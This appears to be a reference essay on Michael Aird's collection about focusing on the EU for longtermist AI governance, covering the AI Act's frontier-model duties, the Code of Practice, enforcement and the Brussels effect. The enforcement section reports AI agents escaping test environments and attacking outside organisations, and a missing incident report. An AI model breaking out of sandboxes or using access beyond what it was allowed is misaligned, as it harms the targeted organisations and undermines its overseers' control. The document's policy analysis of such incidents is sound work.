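# Michael Aird's collection on whether to focus on the EU for longtermist AI governance

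## What Aird collected and the argument it turns on

Michael Aird's *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU...'* (2022) is a list of 14 writings on whether people who come to AI governance out of longtermism, or out of concern about existential risk, should focus on the European Union (EU). Aird posted it under the username MichaelA on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Thirteen of the writings are short pieces from the Forum, and most of the writers were asking where they, or people like them, should spend their careers.

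Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists give great weight to existential risks ("x-risks"), which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, because such a catastrophe would also prevent everything that might have come after it. AI governance means the laws, norms and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, as distinct from technical work on making AI systems safe. Many of the listed authors are thinking mainly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks.

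The EU is a very large market. Nicolas (2022), in *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, put its share of world output at 16% after adjusting for price differences, almost level with the United States and China. But the leading AI companies were mostly American or Chinese. Stefan Torges (2019), in *How Europe might matter for AI governance*, named only one leading group in Europe, DeepMind in London, and Britain has since left the EU. The case for focusing on the EU therefore depends mostly on its power to make rules.

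The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts every proposed law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament then negotiate changes and must both agree before the law is adopted. The two are formally equal, but many of the people Lauro Langosco interviewed for *AI policy careers in the EU* (2019) thought the Council was stronger in practice. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and the other two adopted it in 2024. Most of the writings on Aird's list fall between those dates, when the text could still be changed.

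### The list and its author

Aird works on AI governance generally and has never presented himself as a specialist in European law. He once co-led the AI governance and strategy team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He also co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and, by the institute's account, co-directed it until November 2023. He worked at RAND's research centre on AI and security before moving to Longview Philanthropy, where he leads AI grantmaking.

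Aird first posted the list on 11 February 2022 as a "quick take", the Forum's format for short notes, under a title about "whether/how much people should focus on the EU". He said that Nicolas's post, published eleven days earlier, had partly prompted it. Five of the quick take's ten items had appeared in January 2022, probably because of the AI Act. The Council had just introduced the term "general purpose" AI system into its draft, which gave people who cared about AGI a specific clause to debate. On 6 August Aird turned the quick take into a post of its own. He last edited it on 3 January 2023, by which time he had added four newer items.

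Aird's post lists the items by recency, without annotations. Sorting them by purpose makes it easier to see what each one does.

Three of the collected pieces are career guides. Langosco partly adapted to EU institutions a guide to American AI policy careers by 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. An author using the name careersthrowaway followed with *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* (2020), which also covers foreign policy and international security. JOMG_Monnet wrote the third, *Main paths to impact in EU AI Policy*, in December 2022 and updated it in *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb '24)*, with suggestions for people joining the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

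Another group gives reasons why the EU might matter. Torges described the ways European governments and the EU can influence AI developers. *European Union AI Development and Governance Partnerships* (EU AI Governance, 2022) based its case on the EU's place in international bodies such as the OECD and the G20. The group also includes MathiasKB's 2021 introduction to the AI Act and a note by Aird.

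Only one title, *Argument Against Impact: EU Is Not an AI Superpower*, is plainly a case against focusing on the EU. The same EU AI Governance account published it twelve days after the piece on partnerships. Two other items fall in between. Nicolas gave six main arguments on each side, with some shorter ones, and declined to weigh them. MathiasKB argued in a second post that the EU's importance depends on the path AI development takes.

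Three more items concern the Brussels effect, the tendency of EU rules to shape what companies and governments do outside the EU. Nicolas wrote one, Yadav wrote another on how long the effect takes to appear, and the third is a supplement by Markus Anderljung and Charlotte Siegmann to their long report on the subject. The remaining item is Aird's unpublished project idea on how much policy work outside the US and China affects existential risk, which he offered to share with anyone who messaged him.

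The list leans towards the EU, probably in part because of who chooses to write about the EU on a site like this. Torges said that his organisation chose Europe as an entry point because most of its staff came from there. Nicolas had spent a good deal of his career on the EU's AI rules. He said he thought the EU was relevant and asked readers to challenge him. Torges and Langosco also acknowledged how little they knew. Torges had some undergraduate coursework in law and politics, and none of the people he consulted knew a lot about how European governance works. Langosco had no personal experience of the field. These are reasons to treat the posts as arguments that need testing. They provide little evidence about how EU institutions behave, except where someone reports what an official told them.

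Aird called the collection "quickly made" and "low-effort", and asked readers to tell him what he had missed. In a footnote, he said the missing material probably includes other posts with the Forum's European Union tag, posts that ask a similar question about other causes, and work published elsewhere, including work by people who aren't interested in longtermism but discuss whether to work on AI policy in the EU or somewhere else.

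Aird does not answer the question in the post either. He gave his opinion in a note, *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* (2022), which he also wrote quickly and on a subject he said was outside his expertise. He sorted the reasons into two kinds, influence on AI elsewhere and influence on AI inside the EU, and thought the first kind deserved most of the attention. But he twice told readers that he was not trying to get more people to focus on the EU, which he thought was "probably already getting enough attention" from people in AI governance. That is surprising given Nicolas's estimate, from January 2022, that the effective altruism community had about five full-time workers on EU AI governance in total. Aird did not say what standard he was using, so it is hard to know whether the two disagreed about the facts or only about how many people would be enough.

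### Four premises

Anderljung and Siegmann, in their supplement of August 2022, gave the case for the EU its most explicit form. They drew it partly from Torges and Nicolas. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. EU rules will affect how advanced AI turns out, at least in the places where the rules have effect.
2. It is possible to influence those rules so that the results are better, at least in those same places.
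3. The rules will spread beyond the EU through the Brussels effect.
4. If all of that is true, people who want to shape AI's impact on the world should try to improve the rules.

From these it follows that such people should try to improve the rules.

Anderljung and Siegmann thought the first, second and fourth premises likely. They were unsure about the third, which was a main reason they wrote the report. The report is about 90 pages long and tentatively concludes that parts of the EU regime will spread. They gave brief reasons for the first two premises. They expected the EU to adopt fairly strict rules, which would probably change how developers work, for instance by pushing companies to put more effort into transparency. They admitted that good regulation may be hard to identify, but thought that with enough effort people could improve on what the EU would otherwise produce.

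The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion, but that conclusion is modest. The first three premises require only some effect, some room for improvement and some spread, and each can be true to a very small degree. What matters to a person choosing a job is closer to how much the rules change the course of AI, multiplied by how much one more person can change the rules, multiplied by how far the rules reach. To justify choosing the EU, that product has to be larger than the same product for Washington or for a job at an AI company. Suppose a year of work in Brussels somewhat improves one clause, which binds every large developer and is later copied in several countries. The first three premises all hold, but if the same year in Washington would have done ten times as much good, the person should still have gone to Washington.

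The authors recognized this gap, calling the fourth premise the trickiest after the third because other opportunities might be significantly greater, especially if people can improve EU regulation only at the margin. Their reasoning also applies outside the EU. They wrote that if rules spread from large and strict jurisdictions, there could be a decent argument for working on AI policy in California, whose laws might lead to federal ones.

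Another gap in the argument is that its conclusion is about "people interested in shaping AI's impact on the world", whereas the question in Aird's title is whether *you* should focus on the EU. Some of a few hundred people might be right to work on EU rules while most of them would be better placed elsewhere, and the four premises don't help a reader decide which group they belong to.

The third premise strengthens the argument but is less essential than its prominence suggests. American companies that sell in Europe have to follow European rules there even if those rules don't spread, and Torges thought that even purely regional compliance could affect how such companies develop AI, perhaps by slowing them down. Spread increases the effects of good and bad rules alike. Nicolas therefore counted the EU's influence abroad as a reason to be involved whether or not its approach turned out to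 be sound, because people would need either to promote the approach or to correct it.

### Relevance and career value

Nicolas first called his post "Is the European Union Relevant for AGI Governance?", and Aird's list still uses that title. A commenter objected that it conflated how relevant EU policy is to the trajectory of AI with how valuable it is for someone to do AI-related work in EU policymaking. An argument for relevance is also an argument for the value of the work, since it is worth more to influence an institution that matters. But the work can also be valuable for reasons that have no bearing on whether EU law will affect AI. The commenter's example was animal welfare. EU policy matters a great deal for farmed animals, so a person who trains in Brussels for AI policy can later switch to that cause and still do good.

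Several of Nicolas's arguments are of this second sort. Political capital, personal fit and the small number of people in the field all matter when deciding whether to take a job in Brussels, and they would matter even if the AI Act had no effect on any AI developer. Nicolas had also listed, as a point against the EU, the worry that its rules would slow American research more than Chinese research. The commenter replied that this is a reason to think the EU *relevant*, because if it can do that much harm, preventing the harm would be useful work.

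Nicolas at first disagreed, replying that the value of the work is a function of the EU's relevance, which comes in degrees. The commenter accepted both statements but said the point still held, because the value of the work also depends on other things. Nicolas then thanked the commenter and changed the title to "Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?". He also revised the introduction but left the rest of the text as it was, so each main argument, including the one about political capital, is still followed by a paragraph on how it affects "the EU's relevance".

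Aird had made the same distinction in his own note. He wrote that it covered only why EU laws might be important for AI outcomes, and he set aside the skills, connections and credibility that a person might gain in Brussels and use elsewhere.

The four premises can also be grouped using this distinction. The first and third are about relevance, and readers can check them against what the law requires and how companies and other governments have responded. The second is about whether outsiders or junior officials can change the law's text. The fourth is about how valuable the work is compared with the alternatives, so evidence about the AI Act alone cannot settle it.

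### Later use

The collection drew only three comments, one of which pointed out a typo in the title. Its lasting use has mainly been as a reading list. The Forum's *European Union* page lists it as further reading, and so does 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* (2023), although 80,000 Hours expected the US federal government to be the most significant player for the foreseeable future.

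In February 2026 a few current and former Commission staff published *More EAs should consider working for the EU* ("EAs" are effective altruists). They referred readers interested in AI to Aird's collection in a footnote, but warned that the posts on the subject were all "from a few years ago" and might not reflect the latest thinking in a fast-moving field. When Aird made his last edit, the AI Act was a draft and there was no AI Office. By February 2026 the EU had an office that enforces rules on the companies building the most advanced models, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with detailed safety and security requirements for them.

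## What EU law asks of frontier AI developers, and who can shape it

When Mathias Bonde (MathiasKB on the EA Forum) published his introduction to the AI Act in September 2021, it was still only a prediction that EU rules would affect advanced AI. The Commission's draft classified AI by its intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. In December, Bonde reported on the Forum that the Act now had a section on general-purpose AI systems.

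Nicolas saw a rare opportunity in this. In *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* he argued that the legal meanings of "accuracy", "robustness" and "general purpose" could shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years, because laws last a long time and later policy builds on earlier policy. It is too early to judge that claim, but so far the law has been less stable than he expected. The EU amended the Act within two years of its entry into force, and the accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems still don't apply. The general-purpose category has survived, although negotiators changed its meaning considerably before adopting the law.

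### The duties on general-purpose models

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas like employment and medical devices. It requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and places few obligations on most other uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, however they are used. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

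Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 defines as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with yearly sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

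The Code of Practice turns these short clauses into procedures. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework that sets out how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It has to examine four risks in every case: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reports the results to the AI Office and normally has independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. A developer has two days to file a first incident report after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten after a death.

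Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties and has to show by other means that it meets them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and its drafters borrowed from them. The EU probably contributes more by making the rules enforceable than by adding new ones. A company can loosen its own policy when a competitor gets ahead, but once it also uses that policy to comply with the Act, it has to justify the change to a regulator that can fine it.

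### Enforcement so far

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

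Its first hard case came from accidents during testing. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said its requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

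*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. So the AI Office has shown that it can demand information from frontier developers, but it has yet to fine one or publicly order one to change anything. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, in which its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

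The office is also small for the job. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the office's powers were adequate but that it needed more political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

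### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act just before enforcement began. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It mainly delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

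The recitals, which explain the purpose of the changes, mention no delay to the duties on frontier models and no change to the compute threshold. The changes make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. Previously, the same company had to have developed both the product and the model. The Commission, however, lost the option of approving a code of practice through a formal legal act. The reason given in the recitals is that codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one creates no legal presumption that a company complies.

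### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act is product law, and most of its duties start when a company places something on the EU market. If the most dangerous models never go on sale, most of those duties would not apply to them. In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This position is most convincing for a model that the developer later sells, since the developer can hardly assess the risks properly if it starts on release day. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is doubtful that an agent escaping from a laboratory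 test counts as that. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not agreed on how far the office's powers reach before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

The Commission's case is even weaker for a model that never goes on sale. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a developer's own model when it serves "purely internal processes", provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The exemption might cover an unreleased model used only for research but not one used to write the code for a lab's commercial models, because that model would arguably be essential to the product. No court has ruled on the exemption's limits.

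Even after a favourable ruling, the AI Office would lack the right powers, since it cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. He wanted regulators to spell out what they could demand instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. This gap is serious for longtermists, many of whom worry most about a system that speeds up AI research inside a lab before anyone outside has seen it.

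### Whether 10^25 operations still finds the right models

The compute threshold has a different weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute.

DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows how early this became a problem. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters active for each token (a piece of text) times the number of tokens in the training data. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then built its R1 model on V3. In January 2025, less than six months after the Act came into force, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

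The gap grows over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with that much compute in December 2023 using only about 4 × 10^23 operations by December 2026. Later estimates of the pace are faster. The threshold also counts only training compute, so it misses whatever a model gains from reasoning for longer when someone uses it.

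Frontier developers are still likely to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because they have mostly used efficiency gains to make better models. The models that stay below it come from companies behind the frontier that train efficiently, and these can be as capable as the leading models of a year or two earlier. The threshold also still covers older models that no longer look dangerous.

The Act has remedies for both errors. The Commission can change the threshold, release a developer that shows its model doesn't belong in the category, or designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities and reach. An independent Scientific Panel can also alert the AI Office to a model that needs attention. How well the category works therefore depends on the judgement of a fairly small number of officials and experts. The second premise is about whether outsiders can influence those people or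 become one of them.

### How people got into the process

General-purpose AI entered the text through the Council. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency, then chairing the negotiations among governments, proposed a clause that mostly kept such systems out of the law, since offering one would not by itself create any duties. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, had been pressing for the law to cover them. A comment under Nicolas's post from January 2022 advertised a job on the institute's EU team.

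The Council's position of December 2022, adopted six days after ChatGPT came out, extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct. The final compromise kept the duties and applied the heaviest ones to models above the compute threshold.

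ChatGPT probably did more than any advocate to make politicians want these rules. But people had already been arguing over the clause for a year when ChatGPT was released, which gave the early participants a better chance to shape the rules. Nicolas wrote in a comment that, in negotiations he had seen, expertise made a big difference only when few people had it. He gave the example of Estonia, which has far more influence in discussions of digital government than its economic size would suggest.

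The Code is the best evidence for the second premise. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly a thousand participants commented. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about extinction risk, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk management. He had co-written the four-premise argument for working on EU rules three years earlier, so the second premise came true at least in his case.

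Both men now sit on the Scientific Panel, for which the European Commission recruited 60 experts. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. These were niche concerns in Brussels when Nicolas wrote.

Still, Bengio had a Turing Award and Anderljung had years of published work on AI governance, so their success doesn't tell a recent graduate much. But *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by current and former Commission staff, says that even relatively junior officials often have substantial discretion over technical matters, such as the kinds of evaluations that frontier companies must run. It adds that in some posts, an official has nearly exclusive control over whole chapters of a proposed law.

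They were recruiting, so their claims need some discounting, but they were also candid about the limits. They thought that most Commission jobs have fairly little impact, and that influence depends much more on being in the right unit than on seniority. Overtly political decisions are harder to influence. A well-placed junior official could hardly have stopped the Commission from dropping its farm animal welfare reforms in 2023 after mass protests by farmers.

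The best place to work has also changed. JOMG_Monnet's *Main paths to impact in EU AI Policy* came out two days after the Council settled its position in December 2022, before the negotiations with Parliament. By the February 2024 update, the Council and Parliament had reached a political deal. Someone starting in 2026 would mostly interpret and enforce rules, or prepare the next revision of the Code.

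Technical standards are a slower way to shape the rules. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for meeting the high-risk requirements. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply, whereas following the Code gives no such presumption. Experts join the work through their national standards bodies, and it can take years, which favours companies that can pay staff to attend. The drafts ran so late that the Omnibus cited missing standards as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. For general-purpose models, the Code fills the gap until a standard exists, so people concerned with extreme risks have had more reason to work on the Code than on standards.

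### Pressure, politicisation and priorities

Others can influence the rules too, and many of them want weaker ones. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. That July the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The companies got much of what they wanted on high-risk AI, but the duties on frontier models started on schedule. One possible reason is that the frontier duties fall on a few mostly American firms, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands of European ones. The EU might still weaken the frontier duties if the US made that a condition of a trade deal.

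Nicolas had a more basic worry, that policy work on AGI could itself do harm. Politicians who learn how powerful AGI would be might want to build it first. Once safety becomes a political topic, interested parties have reason to fund research that sways the debate, as happened with tobacco and climate change. Companies might under-report risks, or release a powerful system early to show their confidence in it.

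The concern about a race has lost some of its force, because governments no longer need longtermists to tell them that AI is powerful, but it still applies. In a 2026 press release, the European Commission presented the Act as a framework for managing AI risk and also called for investment in Europe's own "sovereign" advanced AI. The law gives companies a reason to under-report, but it also makes doing so an offence, and OpenAI's missing report is at least a breach that officials can pursue. Nicolas's last point is harder to answer. He wrote that nobody could show with certainty that any particular recommendation would improve on what the EU would have done anyway, and that remains true of the Code.

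Other critics think longtermists have had too much influence. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* described effective altruism as one of the movements competing to decide which risks the EU puts first. The complaint has a basis in the Code, which requires developers to always examine the four risks that safety researchers had emphasised but sets looser requirements for discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in March 2025 because it thought the text neglected the public's access to reliable information.

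Loss of control and cyberattacks are hard to call speculative after a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other organisations, but critics can accept that and still object to the balance between the EU's rules. The rules on catastrophic risk started on time, while those that would protect job applicants from a biased hiring system now start sixteen months late. Late standards and business lobbying explain this difference better than effective altruism does. Even so, longtermists who want the frontier rules to survive the next revision will need allies in the Parliament, and many of the most likely allies care most about the rules that the EU postponed.

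## Whether EU rules change AI outside Europe

Most of the world's AI users live outside the EU. The third premise is that the EU's rules on frontier models, if it keeps them, will affect those users anyway. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In the de facto effect, companies follow EU rules outside the EU even though no law there requires them to. In the de jure effect, other governments adopt laws influenced by EU law.

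### Bradford's conditions

Bradford attributed the de facto effect to markets rather than diplomacy, and gave five conditions for it. The EU market has to be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The EU needs the regulatory capacity to write detailed rules and punish violations. Its rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise they add nothing abroad. The targets have to be inelastic, meaning they can't easily escape the rules by moving. Consumer protection usually meets this condition, because hardly anyone leaves the EU to avoid a regulation. Finally, the product has to be hard to divide, so that making one version for everyone costs less than making separate versions for the EU and the rest of the world.

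The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the standard example. It was stricter than most privacy laws, carried large fines and covered a market of about 450 million people. Companies that had rebuilt their databases and consent systems for Europe often had little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR's rights to delete their data and to take it to another service. They also count six countries that had already adopted similar rules, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand. But the EU may not deserve all the credit, since some scholars trace the spread of its earlier privacy rules to a Council of Europe treaty that predates them.

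### A forecast for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung broke Bradford's conditions into smaller parts, applied them to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, and compared the draft with older EU rules on privacy, product liability and product safety. They collected no new data on companies.

Their analysis centers on comparing profits. Suppose a company would earn €100 million outside the EU from a non-compliant product and €95 million from a compliant one, which also costs €2 million more to run. If maintaining two versions costs €10 million, the company makes €93 million by selling the compliant version everywhere and €90 million by selling both. If maintaining two versions costs only €3 million, it makes €97 million by selling both, so the EU's rules don't change what it sells elsewhere. The cost of a second version tends to be high when compliance requires "early forking", a change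 so early in development that the company has to build two products from then on.

The draft's high-risk category covered an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Within that category, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect was particularly likely for medical devices, since manufacturers run expensive safety studies on one product for the whole world. They also thought it was plausible for some tools that manage workers and, with less confidence, for legal software and some biometric systems. They expected little effect for credit scoring or government uses, where markets are mostly national.

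Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules might have a de facto effect on some general-purpose models, which they called foundation models, even though the draft didn't cover them. For example, a business that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 might demand by contract that the model meet EU requirements. But developers could forbid high-risk uses, as OpenAI then did. And if a business could comply by fine-tuning or filtering the model, the developer wouldn't need to change the model itself.

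They described four channels for the de jure effect:

- **Blueprint:** governments copy an EU law because they think it will serve their own goals. Siegmann and Anderljung expected most from this channel, especially in countries without large AI companies to object.
- **Multilateral bodies:** the EU promotes its approach in negotiations and in organisations that write technical standards.
- **De facto pressure:** companies that already follow EU rules lobby for the same rules at home, so that domestic competitors bear the same costs. The authors found this documented for only one EU scheme, on environmental management.
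- **Conditionality:** the EU makes trade or other benefits depend on similar laws. They thought this implausible for the AI Act as drafted.

Alex Engler had made a more sceptical case two months earlier in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He agreed that manufacturers of regulated products would often follow EU rules worldwide, because a second production line is expensive. He thought software was more flexible, though. He expected LinkedIn to apply the rules widely because it can't easily separate its European users from the rest, but a developer of hiring software already builds different models for different jobs and languages, and could follow the rules only in its European models. He also expected foreign companies and governments to help write the technical standards, so the EU wouldn't set the rules alone.

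The disagreement is partly about what "Brussels effect" means. Engler reserved the term for rules that the EU sets unilaterally through the pull of its market, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung counted any spread that the EU causes. Engler's distinction between LinkedIn and hiring software is still useful for frontier models, which he didn't discuss. They are closer to LinkedIn, since one model serves customers everywhere.

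Siegmann and Anderljung were about 75% confident that it would be good for EU rules to have a stronger effect abroad. A stronger effect gives companies a reason to meet strict rules instead of looking for lax ones, and lets other governments regulate with less fear of hurting their own industry. Similar rules might also help developers in different countries agree on what the risks are. But a bad rule is harder to fix once many countries have it, and there is less room to try alternatives. The effect might also reach American companies more than Chinese ones. Siegmann and Anderljung were more confident about improving the EU's rules than about spreading them, and expected improving them to be more valuable.

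### If AI becomes a race

These forecasts assume that companies want European customers. Mathias Bonde's *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* (2022) considered what happens if they no longer do. Bonde replaced strictness in Bradford's list with the EU's interest in regulating, and checked the new list against two kinds of take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

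In the slow take-off, companies improve AI step by step and sell each version, and all five conditions hold. In the fast one, governments and a few companies race for a prize that goes mostly to the winner. The EU still wants to regulate and developers still prefer a single version, but the other three conditions fail:

- **Market size:** the winner stands to gain so much that giving up European sales is worth it.
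- **Regulatory capacity:** member states block rules that conflict with their national interests, and the EU has no diplomatic tools strong enough to change a race between outsiders.
- **Inelastic targets:** developers that EU rules slow down either move away or lose to others that do.

The last of these adds less than it seems to, because the leading developers are already outside the EU. The EU's influence on them depends on whether they keep selling there, which the point about market size already covers.

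The commenter MaxRa doubted that companies would resist regulation so much, because executives and shareholders might grow worried about losing control of AI and might welcome outside help even if it had large downsides. Bonde agreed in the comments that a fast take-off doesn't imply everything else in his scenario. He had grouped the features to get two distinct cases, and a fuller analysis would look at all the combinations.

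Late 2026 is one of those combinations. Companies still lead and want European customers. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) found that developers did not delay or withhold any publicly released model from the EU in the first five months of the year. That fits the slow column. But developers gave some powerful models only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, which had been widely available, and its restricted model Mythos. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

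Bonde imagined developers leaving the European market by choice, so his table has no row for an export order, which can remove a developer that wants to stay. Access to 450 million customers has little influence when the company no longer makes the decision. The table's slow column still describes ordinary commercial models well, but the fast column increasingly fits the most dangerous models, which longtermists care about most.

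### Copying, soft power and testing

Aird's *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* lists three ways besides Bradford's mechanism that EU rules can have influence abroad, and gives all of them significant weight.

Copying is similar to the blueprint channel, but Aird gives more mundane reasons for it. Officials are busy and may lack expertise, and a law the EU has already tried is easier to defend if something goes wrong. As an example, Nicolas writes in *Will the EU regulations on AI matter to the rest of the world?* (2022) that Commission staff were surprised when Indian and Japanese officials asked to come to Brussels to discuss the GDPR with the people who had designed it.

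Aird used "soft power" to mean that EU rules and diplomacy can make a policy seem normal, so that politicians elsewhere can propose it without sounding extreme. The EU can also serve as a testing ground. People could try a policy there, where the stakes are lower because the EU is unlikely to lead in AI, and use what they learn in Washington, London or Beijing. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) similarly says that the Code's open drafting process offered other governments both good practice and cautionary tales. A government might also learn from the delay to the high-risk rules, and write its standards first or regulate fewer uses. Its law would then be less like the AI Act, so a count of laws that copy the Act would miss this kind of EU influence.

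A law can also spread without doing any good. Nicolas thought the most likely failure was an ineffective law, and imagined developers ticking a box to confirm that their algorithm was "aligned with humanity's values", much as people click through cookie banners. Such a law would be easy to copy and would reduce the pressure for a better one.

In a December 2022 EA Forum post, Yadav investigated the "Brussels gap", the time the Brussels effect takes to arrive. A five-year gap might not matter much for a product safety law, but AI can change a lot in that time. ChatGPT, for example, did not exist five years before the end of 2026. The de facto effect is more likely to arrive in time because companies can change their practices before a law applies.

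### What companies have done

Developers don't want to pay to train a separate frontier model for Europe, but it's less clear how far this makes EU rules affect AI elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports two opposing views. Christoph argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by region than GDPR compliance was, because a developer can offer the same trained model everywhere while giving full documentation to Europeans and less to everyone else. He thinks frontier models may be an exception, since the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures already apply to the model itself, so signatories will in practice follow them worldwide.

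Only some of the Code's duties are likely to change what developers do outside Europe. A developer that tests whether a model can help make a bioweapon, or protects the model against theft, does so once for the whole world. But it need not share its reports to the AI Office outside the EU. Safeguards fall in between, because a company could switch off a filter on dangerous answers in some regions. So the measures that matter most for existential risk are among those most likely to take effect outside Europe.

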